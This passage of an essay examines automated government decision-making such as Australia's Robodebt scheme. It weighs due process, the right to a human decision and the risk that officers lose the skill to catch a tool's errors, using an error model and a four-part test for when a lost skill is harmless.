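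Robodebt repeated the same mistake for tens of thousands of people, so staff needed a way to have the scheme stopped as well as authority over individual files. The Royal Commission recommended genuine consultation with frontline staff before new programmes begin, better ways for them to give feedback, and time in frontline roles for senior officials. These changes would help willing managers learn about problems, but Robodebt's managers had already heard about them. A stronger rule would require a department to suspend an automated process once staff had shown that a certain share of its decisions were wrong, and to keep it suspended until somebody independent had examined it. Green's proposal for public review before adoption might have caught the problem even earlier, because the 2015 pilots had shown that only about 40% of people got in touch.

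### Reasons and appeal

In "Technological Due Process" (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron proposed protections for people affected by automated decisions. American due process generally requires the government to tell people why it is taking something from them and to let them object. Citron argued that automated systems undermined both requirements. The systems also let programmers make policy by accident when translating legal rules into code. In Colorado, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system.

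She proposed that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision. She also proposed that officials who hear appeals learn about automation bias and explain in detail why they relied on a computer's output. Agencies should test their software, make its code public, and avoid automating decisions that call for discretion. Applying the rule about a "good reason" for missing an appointment would clearly call for discretion.

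An audit trail would have helped the woman with the false debt. A notice showing A$1,000 in a fortnight when she had no job would have revealed the mistake immediately. The Royal Commission recommended similar measures, including plain explanations, a clear path to review, and publishing the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them.

However, an appeal helps only the people who make one. Many of the people Robodebt affected were poor or ill, or had moved on with their lives, and the plaintiffs in the nH Predict lawsuit allege that hardly anyone appealed. If a department can correct the few cases that people contest and keep the money from the rest, it may have little financial reason to change. The tribunal that heard Robodebt claimants' appeals understood the error, but it did not publish its first-level decisions, so other claimants could not easily use them.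 The commission recommended publishing the significant decisions and bringing them to the attention of senior officials. A stronger rule would require a department that loses a case about its method either to appeal or to stop using that method altogether.

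## Does losing the skill matter if the machine decides better?

Giving officers time, authority and practice costs money, and a department may see no reason to spend it if its software makes fewer mistakes than its officers. The department may still have a reason if officers need their skill to catch the software's mistakes, or if claimants are entitled to a decision from a person who can judge.

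### Skill as a safeguard

If officers catch some of a tool's mistakes, the number that get through is:

remaining errors = machine errors × (1 − share caught)

Suppose the benefits tool gets 100 of every 1,000 files wrong, and officers who learned the job without it catch half of these mistakes. The department then replaces the tool twice. Each new version is more accurate, but the officers get less practice and catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

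| Tool and officers | Machine errors | Share caught | Remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool, skilled officers | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Second tool, rusty officers | 60 | 10% | 54 |
| Third tool, unskilled officers | 20 | 0% | 20 |

The second tool makes 40% fewer mistakes than the original, but mistakes harm slightly more claimants because the officers' skill declined faster than the tool improved. With the third tool, claimants are better off than ever before, although the officers now catch none of its mistakes.

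These figures hold only if every day is alike. On a bad day, perhaps after an update that makes the software misread hospital letters, either tool might get 300 files wrong. If the original tool's skilled officers still caught half of those mistakes and the third tool's unskilled officers caught none, the third tool would leave 150 more mistakes that day. It leaves 30 fewer on an ordinary day, so five ordinary days make up for one bad day, and the third tool is worse overall only if more than one day in six is bad.

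Few departments would keep a tool that failed so often. But a mistake may do more harm on a bad day, for instance if so many people lose their payments at once that the local food bank runs out. If each mistake on a bad day does ten times as much harm as usual, it takes fifty ordinary days to make up for one bad day. The third tool is then worse if more than one day in 51 is bad, or about five working days a year. A department could easily miss a problem this rare, because if bad days occurred at random at that rate, a trial lasting twenty working days would have about a two-in-three chance of including no bad days.

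The model leaves out cases where officers reject good advice. If the skilled officers also overruled 2% of the original tool's correct recommendations, they would add 18 mistakes on an ordinary day and 14 on a bad one. Assuming all mistakes are equally harmful, the third tool would then be worse only if more than about one day in four were bad.

It also leaves out the burden of keeping officers skilled. The department has to pay for training, and officers have to practise on real claims. If they decided 50 files without the tool and got 15% of them wrong, seven or eight claimants would get a wrong decision, compared with one if the third tool had decided those files. The department would be asking a few people to accept worse decisions now so that others would be safer if the tool failed.

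The most serious omission is errors that nobody can see. Someone had to be able to recognise mistakes to establish that the third tool makes only 20. If everyone with that skill left, the department's count might fall to zero while the real number rose.

### Reasons from someone who can answer for them

A claimant might accept all these figures and still object that nobody had judged her case. Tasioulas develops this objection for courts in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*. He imagines software replacing appeal judges and assumes a modest view of the rule of law, with requirements such as that laws be public, clear and stable, and that officials decide according to them. This view is the most favorable to machines because it values consistency.

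Tasioulas's main opponent is the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who would let software replace judges if expert lawyers found its opinions at least as persuasive as those of human judges. Volokh says to "consider the output, not the method". Tasioulas replies that the method matters too. In his view, the rule of law respects people's ability to reason, because they can work out what the law requires, plan accordingly, and expect officials to be guided by the same rules. A machine could reach lawful results without being guided by any rule, much as one program learned to tell wolves from huskies partly by the snow in the pictures.

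Programs that predict rulings raise a similar problem. *Algorithms and adjudication* (Lucy, 2023) describes one that predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with 79% accuracy on average. It used common groups of words in the court's judgments, without applying any law. Lucy argues that people who want algorithms to decide hard cases are trying to replace adjudication, not improve it.

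A machine that gave good reasons would meet part of Tasioulas's objection. He wants litigants to get reasons that they can understand, that justify the ruling in law, and that actually caused it. Current language models can write readable legal reasons, but if a model produces the result first and the justification afterwards, Tasioulas would call the justification "fool's gold". Researchers might find a way to check which reasons caused a ruling, but some human judges would fail the same check because they also rationalise.

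Giving good reasons would not answer the rest of the objection. A judge commits herself to a ruling and can answer for it to the person it affects. Tasioulas thinks a machine can't make such a commitment. The people who designed and chose the machine can answer for those choices, but he regards this as a different, less personal kind of responsibility. He also values the reciprocity between a judge and a litigant who both try to follow the same law and recognise each other as able to reason about it. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami has found that offenders she works with prefer a human judge even when they know a human might make more errors. Tasioulas takes this as a sign that they want to be respected as people who can reason, though they might just hope for leniency.

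A plan in Nevada shows how a claimant could receive a signed decision with reasons even though no one had judged her case. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the state wanted to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. An AI tool would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend a decision with supporting analysis. A human referee would sign the decision if she agreed and revise it if she didn't. If she revised it, the state's employment department would investigate the discrepancy. Five minutes may be too short for her to work out whether she agrees. A referee who had never worked through such a case herself would also find it hard to defend the ruling to the claimant. So if claimants are entitled to a decision-maker who can answer for the ruling, they need one who has kept the skill of judging cases.

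Tasioulas accepts that greater accuracy or efficiency could outweigh these values in some settings. India's courts have a backlog of 30 million cases and Brazil's have 100 million, and someone who never gets a hearing receives no answerable reasons. He also considers the objection that he is comparing machines with ideal judges. He answers that human judges could at least live up to the ideal, so people can reasonably hope for it. That is a fair reason to reform courts, but it doesn't help a litigant whose judge doesn't listen.

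### The right to a human decision

Some lawyers want a legal right to a human decision. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's conduct on an automated profile of their personality, and Article 22 of the GDPR is a later version of the same idea. Shany (2023) considers whether this could become a human right, and says new human rights have been justified in the past by moral claims, an analysis of the problem, and broad political support. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, concentrates on the moral claims and rejects each of them.

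Huq takes the strongest opposing example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and the authorities refused her federal housing assistance. No one discovered the mistake until one conscientious person looked into it. Huq agrees that this is troubling but points out that a right to human review would also belong to people the machine had correctly refused, whom he calls "Elizabeth Taylors". Some of them would win, perhaps because they were wealthier or better informed, and would receive help that could have gone to someone in greater need.

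Huq also cites American sentencing. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more discretion. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. This is good evidence that discretion has drawbacks, but it doesn't measure how many sentences were wrong. Huq notes that deciding whether a difference in sentences is unjustified requires a view about why courts punish.

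Huq also does not accept that human decisions are more dignified. A claimant may find it humiliating to explain her failings to a powerful stranger, who may dislike her. If she wants to understand a complex prediction, another program might explain it better than a human reviewer. A machine that gave good reasons would therefore meet most of the demands Huq considers reasonable. He suggests the remaining wish for a person may be "little more than an aesthetic preference". Tasioulas thinks this wish reflects something of real value, and no experiment could show which of them is right.

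Huq would instead guarantee a better decision, usually a "well-calibrated machine decision" that also protects due process, privacy and equality. If a tool ignores a relevant fact, he would rather improve the tool for everyone than have officials correct one case at a time. This is sensible when the same fact affects thousands of people. It works less well for a recent local change, such as the cancelled bus route, because the designers can't add it until somebody tells them.

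Huq also limits his conclusion. He would not use machines for decisions that involve moral judgment, or where there is nothing suitable to predict. Deciding whether a claimant had a "good reason" for missing an appointment probably falls into both groups, so he might agree with Spaulding about the benefits office without accepting a general doctrine of non-delegation.

Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that this right "has failed on all counts", from accuracy to dignity, and that the law needs other ways to support human agency. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to challenge an AI decision, modelled on due process. If human officers heard the challenges, a department would need a small skilled team rather than hundreds of officers, but the team would see only the cases that claimants chose to contest.

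The Regulatory Review suggests that people who now prefer human decisions may in time demand that governments use AI. That change would undermine a right based on current preferences, but not Tasioulas's argument, which concerns what people have reason to value.

### Rule by algorithm

In *The threat of algocracy*, the legal philosopher John Danaher (2016) asks whether increasing reliance on algorithms makes public decisions less legitimate. He models his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund argues that knowing the right answer doesn't by itself give anyone the authority to rule. Danaher fears that even if algorithms improve decisions, they could leave people with fewer opportunities to take part in making them.

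Danaher considers two responses, resistance and accommodation. A city could resist by refusing to use the algorithms, but it would lose their benefits. Huq reports that in 2018, under pressure from the community, Flint, Michigan, gave up a program that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The people who took over the decisions found defective pipes much less often. A city could instead accommodate the algorithms by helping people understand and influence them, perhaps even by enhancing human abilities. Danaher expects neither response to succeed without risking other things people value about public decisions.

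If the machine gave good reasons for its decision, they would help residents understand it, but residents would still have no part in making it. To take part, they would need to be able to change the result by arguing and to have a say in the machine's goals. A system that revised its plans in response to good objections might give them some influence, but it would also decide which objections were good.

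Danaher's argument supports preserving a different skill than Tasioulas's does. Residents need to be able to argue about where the city should dig first and why, but they can do that even if no engineer remembers how to find a bad pipe without software.

### Skills that nobody misses

The strongest reply to these worries is that people lose skills constantly and rarely regret it. Few adults can work out a square root on paper, and engineers no longer use slide rules. Calculators don't seem to have done much harm to ordinary arithmetic. In a 1986 meta-analysis of 79 studies, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart found that calculators, used alongside traditional teaching, generally improved pupils' pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hold average pupils back, so a tool's effect may depend on when people start using it.

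In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) interviews Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and senior executive at the MetroHealth System. Chehade once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery "don't know how to open the abdomen" and might not be able to deal with complications. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, they didn't need to open it, because the technology had improved enough to handle many of those complications.

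This is one surgeon's recollection, not a study of patients, and surgeons still sometimes have to switch to an open operation. Before the technology improved, patients also depended on older surgeons who could perform one. More importantly, the younger surgeons had exchanged one demanding skill for another. They still operated and had to know what a healthy organ looked like. A doctor who lets software make her diagnoses might not gain a comparable skill. Eric Poon of Duke Health raised this worry at the same event, and said of clinicians who depend on technology, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable."

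The philosopher Andy Clark goes further and questions whether such a person has lost anything. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so it is part of his mind. On this view, it makes little sense to test people without their tools, just as taking away Otto's notebook would not show that he had never known the address.

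Clark's view usefully corrects studies that count every decline in unaided performance as a loss, but the benefits tool seems less like part of the officer's mind than like a colleague whose work she can't check. Otto always has his notebook with him, trusts it, and wrote the entries himself. The officer didn't choose the tool's cutoff, and her department can change the software overnight without telling her. If she trusted the tool as automatically as Otto trusts his notebook, she would also be showing automation bias whenever it was wrong.

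### When a lost skill is harmless

These arguments suggest a test. Losing a skill to a machine is harmless if:

1. the tool is dependable, on bad days as well as ordinary ones;
2. people without the skill can notice when the tool fails, and soon enough to do something about it;
3. other skills that people still need do not rest on the lost one;
4. nobody is entitled to have a person exercise it.

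The error model supports the requirements about dependability and noticing failures. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) reach a similar view about giving tasks to AI agents. They think tasks whose results are hard to check need either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight, and that actions nobody can undo, such as deleting a database, need stricter controls than drafting an email. The requirement about other skills comes from the worry that beginners may need to do simple work before they can do difficult work, and the last requirement comes from Tasioulas.

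Losing the skill of long division is harmless because calculators are dependable and people can still notice when an answer is wrong. A shopper who multiplies $25 by four and gets $1,000 can see that something has gone wrong because she has a rough sense of how large the answer should be. Losing that sense would be harmful. A harmful loss may still be worth accepting if the benefits are large enough, but people who support accepting it have to show that they are.

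Losing the ability to read a map is nearly harmless for a driver with satellite navigation. The system rarely fails, a driver who looks up can usually see that the road has ended, and nobody is entitled to a route he planned himself. It is less clear whether other abilities depend on the skill. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers and found that those who had used GPS more had worse spatial memory when they navigated without it. They retested 13 of the drivers three years later and found that greater GPS use was associated with a steeper decline. The follow-up group was small, and the study did not assign drivers to use GPS, so something else may explain the result.

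Whether losing a skill is harmless depends on where people would use it. A naval officer who can no longer navigate without satellites is at risk, because an enemy can jam or fake the signals, and far from land a false position looks much like a true one. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s but brought it back in 2015 because of such risks.

A doctor who can't find polyps without AI currently fails the test. If the tool misses a polyp and she can't see it either, she won't know the examination has failed, and the patient may not find out for years. This is a problem even though the evidence that AI makes doctors worse at finding polyps is mixed. Other skills, such as deciding which polyps are dangerous, may depend on this one.

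But patients are entitled to a thorough examination, not necessarily one in which a human watches the screen, so better technology could change the verdict. A hospital might have a few experts review a random sample of recordings to check whether the tool was missing too much. The other doctors would not have to be experts, but they would need a backup for days when the tool was unavailable, and the hospital would have to keep training new experts.

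When sentencing, judges could probably stop estimating the odds of reoffending by instinct, because formulas often do this better and courts can check the predictions. Deciding what punishment someone deserves is different. If Tasioulas is right, the defendant is entitled to a decision from a person who can answer for it. Huq's own limits would also rule out using machines for such a heavily moral question.

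Someone who rejects Tasioulas's view could drop the requirement about entitlement, but sentencing would still fail the test. A court can count missed hearings, but it can count unjust sentences only if someone can recognise them. If a machine's sentences gradually became too harsh, only people who could still judge a sentence would be likely to notice. Tasioulas doubts they could keep this ability by discussing hypothetical cases, because he thinks people develop it by making real decisions.
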